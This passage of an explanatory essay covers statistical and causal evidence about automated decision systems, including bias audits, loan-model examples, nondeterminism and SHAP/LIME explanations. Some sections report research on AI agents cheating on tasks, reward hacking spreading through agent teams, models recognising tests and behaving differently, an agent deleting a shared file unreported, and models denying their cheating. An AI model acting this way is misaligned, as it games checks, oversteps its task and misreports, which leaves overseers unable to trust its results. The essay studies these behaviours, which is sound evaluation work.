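The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that failed once in every 1,000 uses would get through 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, so the developer can't confidently rule that rate out. That rate would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The developer would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses.

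Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the lender ran its model 3,000 times on the same application, it would get 3,000 identical answers and learn no more than from one. To resemble real use, the trials need the same mix of easy and hard cases. A lender can get reasonably close by sampling its past applicants, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a harder job because it doesn't know in advance what people will ask. If the tests leave out the kind of request that causes the failure, running more tests of the same kinds will not reveal it.

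### People missing from the records

The lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 approved applicants repay, so 90% of the approvals were correct. If every refused applicant would have defaulted, the model was right about 9,500 of the 10,000 people. If they would all have repaid, it was right about only 4,500. The true number is presumably somewhere in between, but the lender can't narrow it down from its records.

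Hiring has the same problem, often worse. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, which returns a filtered list. Nobody records whom the platform leaves out, so the agency cannot tell whether the list fairly represents the eligible candidates. The agency also does not systematically learn what happens to candidates after it sends a shortlist to the employer.

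People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but did not appear in the agency's data. An impact ratio cannot detect this exclusion, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. In the audit, Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the agency's candidates with official labour statistics, which cover a wider population than the agency's own records.

Sometimes records don't state which group a person belongs to. Suppose 1,000 more people had applied to the lender without stating their group. Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds by assuming that all the unlabelled people belong to one group, and that the lender either refused them all or approved them all. If they all belonged to group B, its approval rate would lie between 2,000/6,000 and 3,000/6,000, or 33% and 50%. With group A still at 60%, the impact ratio would be between 0.56 and 0.83, so nobody could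 tell whether the lender met the four-fifths guideline.

Missing demographic data is common in real audits. Among the New York audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most. Where the researchers could calculate bounds, 70% of the impact ratios might have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share was still 28%.

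### Averages and convenient measures

In Barcelona, men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, so an auditor who compared only those results would have missed other disparities. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. The ratio was 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55 and 0.295 for non-binary candidates, although the estimate for non-binary candidates rests on only 285 records.

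Splitting the data more finely isn't enough to solve this. If auditors test 100 job types at the usual 5% significance level, about five will show a significant gap by chance even if the employer treats everyone alike. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* therefore reports the share of positions with adverse impact before and after a statistical correction for multiple tests, along with the pooled ratio for each occupation. Readers need both the pooled and the separate figures because either alone can mislead.

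A company can also pick a flattering measure. The lender approved every applicant with a good loan history and refused everyone else. It could truthfully announce that applicants with the same loan history had the same chance of approval, regardless of group. The announcement would also be true if the lender ran model 2, which does not use loan history.

For tools that produce scores, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure is questionable because an employer might interview only the top tenth of candidates, and groups with equal shares above the median could have very unequal shares in the top tenth. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for using metrics that don't match how employers use the tools.

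The choice of measure matters just as much in tests of AI capabilities. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 frontier models attempt cybersecurity tasks and checked 1,518 records of their work one by one. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating (looking up a published solution, for example). For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating. A developer that published only the pass rate would accurately report how many tasks its model passed, but not how many it solved without cheating.

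Cheating is also difficult to count. NIST reviewed earlier runs on 40 cybersecurity tasks and identified only four cases of agents finding a solution online, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3. The newer models may cheat more, but the reviewers also looked for different things in the two reviews. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, though presumably not for any others that an agent finds.

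### When conditions change

Outcome figures reflect the conditions in which they were collected. Yoo gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded by algorithm and did extremely well until 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the algorithm faced circumstances it had never encountered. Some people similarly blame the failure of Zillow's home-buying business on the pandemic, which disrupted past patterns in the housing market. More data from before the change would not have helped in either case.

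Less dramatic changes can also limit what an audit establishes. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year would have been a poor guide to the other. Auditing methods are also sensitive to changes in the data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a threshold for flagging biased decisions worked poorly on data unlike those used to set it, and recommends setting a new one for each deployment.

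The lender would encounter this if it opened a branch in a town where people with good loan histories live in both kinds of neighbourhood, because models 1 and 2 would approve different people there.

For AI agents, a relevant change can be as small as which other agents they work with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tested agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate how often a team cheats. The 3/n bound would also fail, because one agent's failure makes the next more likely.

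Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions. A model's cheating rate therefore means little unless the publisher also states the instructions and the setting.

### Bias audits in practice

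New York's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to make companies disclose outcome evidence, and the results are discouraging. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the disclosures of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to job seekers from 13. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that by September 2024 around 25 companies had filed audits, the city had taken no enforcement action, and some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools.

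The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools. The law also covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this themselves, so two employers with the same software could have different duties. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer whose clients set audits aside because they thought humans were too involved in their decisions for the law to apply. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that fail to, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

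Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. An employer can commission an audit, read it and decide not to post it, which *Null Compliance* lists as one option. If employers with bad results do this more often than others, the published audits will make the tools look better than they are.

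The published results look better when counted by ratio than by audit. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the *Null Compliance* sample were above 0.8, but in their own larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap is partly due to the different units being counted. The earlier sample had 13 distinct reports, with about 30 ratios each on average, and if 4% of those are low, a typical report has about one. An employer could summarise the same report as "96% of results passed" or "at least one group fell short".

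An employer that wants a favourable audit result can get one in several ways. The law lets auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the audit would have looked about equally fair however the tool treated real applicants. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate. The researchers do not show that anyone meant to deceive, and carelessness could explain much of this. But a firm could use the same methods to deceive, and readers of the published summary often couldn't tell.

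Applicants currently gain little from the audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on the same study of 391 employers, concludes that nobody can expect job seekers to find or use the disclosures. A central register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would be a fairly cheap way to solve the problem of finding them.

### Models that recognise tests

The lender's model produces the same output for the same application whether an auditor or a customer submits it. But a large language model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave, and might therefore act differently.

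Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Models might not make the distinction unprompted, or behave differently because of it.

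It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress its talk of being tested, it became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This suggests that some of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both findings can be true, because a model may recognize a test without saying so, in which case its statements reveal little about what it noticed.

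*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. That decision seems right, because if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 clean trials put a bound on how often it fails in tests but not on how often it fails in use. More trials of the same kind would not help. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave worse in a test than in use, because it realises that its actions in the test have no real consequences.

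### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of the company's own safety tests. One part measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

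The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9%. This is useful disclosure by most of the standards above. An outside organisation chose the tests, applied them to competing models and published the results for free, whereas most public safety data come from the developers. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. However, it says it pays for the public tests itself, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

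Only the large differences between models are convincing. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain. Averaging over scenarios also hides how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated very occasionally in all 25. A customer whose work resembles that single scenario would care a lot about the difference. Faisal reports that the company publishes results for each of the 11 test environments, so customers can partly check where the cheating occurs.

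None of these rates shows why the models cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have learned in training that shortcuts earn rewards, or it may misread the limits of its instructions, and Google would need to fix these problems in different ways. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate might mean that it avoids loopholes it has noticed, or that it recognised the scenarios as tests, in which case its customers should expect a rate above 0.8%. Asking the models is unlikely to settle which explanation is right. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

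## What makes a causal account of an output replicable?

To find out why a system produced an output, someone has to change something and see whether the output changes. A causal account is replicable if other people can repeat that procedure and get the same answer. This is easy for a one-line lending rule but hard for a large language model.

### Causes and interventions

Vaassen follows the philosopher James Woodward in defining causal explanation. Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known modern versions of this approach to causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the approach.

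Changing a suspected cause can still mislead if it is done carelessly. Low air pressure causes both low barometer readings and storms, and pushing the barometer's needle down does not start a storm. But if an experimenter pushes the needle down only when the air pressure is already low, storms will follow the pushes even though the pushes do not cause them.

Woodward's definition of an intervention rules this out. Suppose an analyst edits the loan history, H, in an application file to see whether the lender's decision changes. The edit is an intervention if it meets four conditions:

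- The edit alone fixes the value of H in the file, whatever the applicant's real history.
- The edit affects the decision only through H. If the software refused every file that someone had altered, the test would fail this condition.
- Nothing that influences the decision by another route also determines which files the analyst edits. An analyst who edited only the files of high earners might break this condition.
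- The other causes of the decision, such as the postcode type, W, keep their values.

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x. The effect on an output Y of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is then a difference:

(Y under do(X = x) in B) − (Y under do(X = x′) in B)

A refused applicant has H = 0 and W = 0, and Y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The analyst compares Y under do(H = 1) with Y under do(H = 0), keeping W at 0. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for model 1, which uses only loan history, and 0 − 0 = 0 for model 2, which uses only postcode type. Her loan history therefore caused the refusal if the lender runs model 1, but not if it runs model 2.

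The analyst could not have learned this from the past decisions, because under either model the lender refused everyone with H = 0 and nobody with H = 1, a gap of 100 percentage points. If the analyst runs all 10,000 files through model 2 twice, once with every H set to 0 and once with every H set to 1, the model refuses the same 5,000 people both times, so the gap is zero. In Pearl's notation, P(refusal | H = 0) is 100%, while P(refusal | do(H = 0)) is 50%.

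Records in which history and postcode don't always vary together could show which of them caused the output, but only if the records also include everything else the model uses. Otherwise an unrecorded factor might explain the difference in outputs.

Critics have long complained that this approach is circular, because intervening on something means causing it to change. The encyclopedia accepts that the approach can't define causation in non-causal terms. The analyst can still learn from it, because she can edit H without first knowing whether H affects the decision.

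The result shows how the model responds to a change in the file, and it may respond differently to a change in the applicant's life. If she actually paid off an old loan, her savings might fall, and a more complicated model might count that against her.

### Inputs, internal computations and training

Someone who asks why the model refused a loan applicant might want to know which inputs or internal computations mattered, or which training data or design choices made the model work that way. To test an answer about inputs, an analyst has to edit the applicant's file. To test one about internal computations, the analyst has to alter numbers inside the model while it runs. To test one about training data or design, the lender has to change the data or design and retrain the model.

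Answering one of these questions usually doesn't answer the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Similarly, an analyst who proves that model 2 responds to the postcode has not shown how it processes the postcode. If model 2 were a neural network, it could process the postcode in many different ways and still make the same decisions.

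A complete description of those internal steps wouldn't explain why the model has them. Loan history and postcode coincide in every training record, so a model could fit the data equally well using either. This one might use the postcode because of the random numbers its training started from, or because an engineer had deleted the loan-history column.

Answers about training are also harder to test. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeated training of one network with identical settings led to substantially different parameters and outputs. If the lender removed some records, retrained once and got model 1, the cause might be the removal or chance. The lender would need to retrain many times with and without those records, then compare how often each model resulted.

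### When either of two factors is enough

Changing one factor at a time can miss real causes. Suppose model 3 approves an applicant only if she has both a good history and the right postcode. An applicant with neither would still be refused if only her history or only her postcode were corrected. The two tests seem to show that neither factor mattered, although the model uses nothing else. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because the bad history and the wrong postcode were each enough to cause the refusal.

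Model 4 is the reverse and approves anyone who has at least one of the two. On the lender's 10,000 records, all four models make exactly the same decisions. They respond differently to edits of the refused applicant's file:

| Model | Approves if | H set to 1 | W set to 1 | Both set to 1 | For her refusal, the poor history was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H = 1 | approves | refuses | approves | necessary and sufficient |
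| 2 | W = 1 | refuses | approves | approves | neither |
| 3 | H = 1 and W = 1 | refuses | refuses | approves | sufficient only |
| 4 | H = 1 or W = 1 | approves | approves | approves | necessary only |

A factor is necessary here if changing it alone would have led to approval. It is sufficient if it guarantees refusal regardless of the other factor's value. Under model 3, the analyst finds the causes only by changing both factors together.

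A sufficient condition is not always a cause. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills seem to guarantee the result, but he would not have become pregnant without them either, whatever else anyone changed. In model 3, by contrast, the poor history determines the outcome for any applicant with the right postcode.

Sometimes one sufficient factor acts before another can. In a standard example, Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock reaches the same spot. The software for model 3 might likewise check loan history first and, if it is poor, stop without looking up the postcode. Editing the inputs would give the same results as in the table, so someone would have to examine the internal steps to find that the postcode played no part in this refusal.

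### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

One objection is that explanations depend on the question, so there may be no single correct account for two people to agree on. A loan applicant may want to know why the lender refused her but approved her sister, while an engineer may want to know why the model uses loan history at all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a pragmatic view in which an explanation might need only to be useful, for example for prediction or control.

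The objection is right about which causes are worth mentioning. Vaassen gives the example of telling someone that he received a rejection letter because he submitted an application, which is a true causal explanation but almost always useless.

But the purpose of a question only affects which of the causes we cite. If the lender runs model 2, it did not refuse the applicant because of her poor loan history, no matter who asks or why.

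The objection does show that analysts must state what they compare and what they hold fixed. Under model 3, improving an applicant's loan history changes the decision only if the applicant has the right postcode, so two analysts could report opposite findings about loan history and both be correct. Raising an applicant's income from €20,000 to €21,000 might change nothing, while raising it to €40,000 might lead to approval.

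### Getting the same output again

For a causal account of an output to be replicable, the same input must produce the same output again, an independent analyst must reach the same account, and the account must correctly predict the effects of interventions not used to build it.

If a system's outputs vary even when the input stays the same, an analyst who edits a file and gets a new decision can't tell whether the edit caused it. The most familiar source of this variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant in 60% of runs with her real postcode and in 40% with a different one. If the analyst ran each version once, the two decisions would match about half the time. With ten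 runs of each, a 20-point gap could still easily be due to chance, but with 100 of each it probably would not be. These runs can show that the postcode affects the chance of refusal, but they can't show that it decided the run the lender acted on.

Users can often turn off random sampling by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Even then, the output can change because computers round numbers. If a computer rounded every result to a whole number, (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 10, while 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 11. Real rounding errors are much smaller, but a language model performs a huge number of additions, and their order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the model processes together.

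*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four models with sampling turned off on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. In one pair of runs on different setups, the first run gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next token and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the texts diverged from there. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation in accuracy.

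A customer of a commercial service can't control most of this. Fu and colleagues showed that changing the other questions a processor was handling shifted a model's token probabilities. The shifts were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for those near 0 or 1, so close decisions are presumably the hardest to reproduce. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identifies changing server load as the main reason commercial models give inconsistent answers. The load changes the batch size, which changes the arithmetic. The company running the servers can fix this, and Thinking Machines Lab has released code to help.

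Providers can also change the model itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one described in the company's published safety evaluation. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation within one version but doesn't stop the provider from replacing that version.

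*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how a causal finding about a model can change over time. Facchini had models from several providers decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, keeping the business pitch fixed while varying the founder's name and university. This intervention, in Woodward's sense, showed that an elite university raised the investment. A year later, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth had the same name and still invested more when the founder had attended an elite university, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, so the original figure was no longer accurate.

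Facchini proposes that every response come with a record of the model version that produced it. The technology for this exists. Abraham and Bucknall found that the model-hosting company Replicate identifies each model by a content hash, a code calculated from the model's files. An analyst who noted the code could later confirm that she was testing an identical copy.

An analyst with an identical model still needs the original input. Suppose the lender's software works out the postcode type from the applicant's address, using a table that the lender has since updated. An analyst who has only the address might give the model W = 1 when the original run used W = 0. A good log would contain the exact values the model received, the version and settings, any random numbers used, and the rule that turned a score into a decision.

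### Getting the same account from another analyst

If a system has two yes-or-no inputs, any competent analyst can try all four combinations and reach the same account. Thirty such inputs have more than a billion combinations, so analysts must choose which to test and may choose differently. Feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution, depend on similar choices.

The problem seems to be worse for accounts of internal computations. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested a tool that searches a network for circuits, which are small parts supposed to produce a particular behavior. Mahale used it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, to study how the model chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into the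 sort of statement a company might file under the AI Act. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement.

Two of those combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement located the behavior mainly in the network's early layers, and the next most common located it in the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers mattered most, the statements still differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of the same size differed 38% of the time, so the tool's results were more consistent than chance, but not consistent enough for an auditor to rely on.

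The 73.2% figure may overstate how often real analysts would disagree, because it counts every combination equally and most analysts would probably choose a few popular ones. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

Different circuits can also represent the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models that had to copy sequences of words. The circuits differed depending on whether the words were common or rare, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This can't explain Mahale's result, because Mahale compared what the GPT-2 circuits did and found almost no agreement. Analysts who disagree should therefore compare what their circuits do before concluding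 that one is wrong.

One remedy is to repeat the search under many settings and keep only what recurs, as *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes. The result then depends less on one analyst's preferences, though it still depends on which settings are included.

Some disagreement might remain however much data analysts have. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes instability due to limited samples, which more data could reduce, from cases in which even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Méloux and colleagues found an extreme example of the second in a tiny network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. A different method, which tests proposed algorithms by intervening on the network's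 internal values, found 159 perfect matches across two algorithms.

All these accounts pair each input with the same output. Two analysts could therefore disagree completely about how the network works inside and still agree on which inputs mattered.

### Predicting new interventions

Analysts can also agree on a false account if they all rely on the same few tests. Suppose two analysts set H to 1 for the refused applicant, see an approval and conclude that loan history alone decides. That is true of model 1, but model 4 would have given them the same result. If they were right, changing H to 0 for an approved applicant with H = 1 and W = 1 would lead to a refusal. Model 4 would still approve her because of her postcode, so this test would expose the mistake.

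Woodward treats the ability to answer "what if things had been different" questions as central to causal explanation. An account can answer these questions correctly only within limits. For example, Hooke's law correctly predicts the force of a stretched spring until the spring stretches so far that it breaks. An account of a lending model might hold for ordinary incomes but fail for very high ones, so it should state the range over which analysts have tested it.

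Testing an account on the cases used to build it gives much weaker evidence than testing it on new ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that explanations can look faithful on the original cases and then fail on others. An auditor can guard against this by choosing new edits after the lender commits to its account.

Facchini's finding about elite universities did fairly well on a test of this kind. Facchini tried six models on six business pitches, and the premium appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from the same model, so the account held for five models but was unreliable for the sixth.

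## Can explanations of scoring models meet the causal standard?

Explanations of scoring models can meet the causal standard, but those from the most popular tools usually don't. These tools produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has given its output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all run altered files through the model, much as an analyst would to test a causal account. LIME and SHAP then condense the results into a feature attribution, with one number per factor, and this step causes most of the problems.

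### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to be accurate near one case. For a refused loan applicant, it works roughly like this:

1. Make many altered copies of her file.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble her real file.
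4. Fit a linear formula with only a few factors to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The refused applicant has H = 0 (a poor loan history) and W = 0 (the wrong postcode type). Under model 1, which approves anyone with H = 1, LIME would give H a coefficient of 1 and W a coefficient of 0, which is correct. Under model 3, which approves only people with both H = 1 and W = 1, no linear formula fits all four possible files. If LIME weights the four files equally, each factor gets a coefficient of 0.5. If a file with one change counts a quarter as much as the original, and a file with two changes a sixteenth as much, each factor gets 0.2. Neither result shows that she would have to change both factors to be approved. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may be unfaithful when the model is highly non-linear even near the case, and they suggest telling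 users how well the formula fits.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the "winnings" are the gap between this applicant's output and the average output, and the members are the factors in her file. The method reveals the factors one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

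φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution to factor i, F is the set of all factors, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the factors in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors it is always ½, so the attribution to loan history is:

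φ(H) = ½ [v(H) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(H and W) − v(W)]

The formula leaves open how to fill in the unknown factors, and there are two options. One is to copy their values from a random past file, regardless of the known factors. The other is to copy them only from past files that match the known factors, which preserves the correlations in the data. Suppose the lender uses model 1, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. It approved half of its 10,000 past applicants, so the baseline is 0.5.

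| Known about the applicant | Expected output, filling in independently | Expected output, filling in by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| H = 0 and W = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row differs. Independent filling gives the applicant a good loan history half the time, and model 1 approves those files. Filling by correlation never does, because everyone in the records with W = 0 also has H = 0. The attributions are therefore:

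- **Independent filling, H:** ½ (0 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.5
- **Independent filling, W:** ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0) = 0
- **Filling by correlation, H:** ½ (0 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0) = −0.25
- **Filling by correlation, W:** ½ (0 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0) = −0.25

Independent filling measures how far each entry in the file moved this model's output away from the average, while filling by correlation measures how much each fact about the applicant would change a forecast of the output. Someone who knew only her postcode could correctly forecast a refusal, so filling by correlation gives the postcode half the credit even though model 1 never uses it.

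Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue for independent filling. When an analyst sets one input to a model, the other inputs stay as they were, so independent filling matches what Pearl's do-notation describes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with correlations and used independent filling only as an easier approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right quantity. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the two depends on the application, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

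For a causal account of an output, Janzing and colleagues are right. All four of the example models make the same decisions on the lender's records, so filling by correlation gives them all the same attributions. An outsider could calculate those numbers from the past decisions without ever running the model. Independent filling does better, but it has a blind spot too:

| Model | Approves if | SHAP for H and W, independent filling | SHAP for H and W, by correlation | Correcting only H | Correcting only W |
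|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H = 1 | −0.5 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 | approves | refuses |
| 2 | W = 1 | 0 and −0.5 | −0.25 and −0.25 | refuses | approves |
| 3 | H = 1 and W = 1 | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.25 and −0.25 | refuses | refuses |
| 4 | H = 1 or W = 1 | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.25 and −0.25 | approves | approves |

Both versions give models 3 and 4 identical numbers. Under model 4, the applicant could have got the loan by correcting either factor, but under model 3, correcting only one would not have changed the decision.

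Each way of filling in also has practical problems. Independent filling creates files such as H = 1 with W = 0, which no past applicant had, and a complicated model may behave strangely on them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "out-of-distribution" problem. Filling by correlation avoids such files but needs enough matching records, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that it is highly sensitive to sparse data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version that also credits a factor for its indirect effects through other factors. To use it, the lender would need to know how the applicant's circumstances affect each other in real life.

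### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ to change the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed giving these to people affected by automated decisions. For a rejected applicant, a search program looks for the most similar file that the model would approve and reports how the two files differ. The CJEU suggested that this kind of causal statement could be enough under the GDPR, and anyone who can run the model can check it by making the reported change to the applicant's file and running the model again. Counterfactual search therefore comes closest of the three methods to the causal standard.

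A counterfactual explanation can leave out relevant factors. Under model 4, a good loan history and a different postcode are equally small changes, so the lender can mention the history and omit the postcode. The 2017 paper warns that a counterfactual that doesn't change a protected attribute, such as race, is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. It suggests giving people several different counterfactuals.

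With more factors, the lender has far more counterfactuals to choose from. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, generated counterfactuals for a common type of model on a German credit dataset with 20 factors, and found more than 100 for each person. Which one counts as closest depends on how the program measures similarity, for example how many euros of income it treats as equal to a year of employment.

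### Disagreement and instability

Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

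LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. Under model 1, LIME gives loan history an attribution of 1 because it estimates the effect of changing the factor, while SHAP gives it −0.5 because it estimates how far the applicant's own value moved the output from the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help specialists, but an applicant who receives only the numbers can't tell what they measure.

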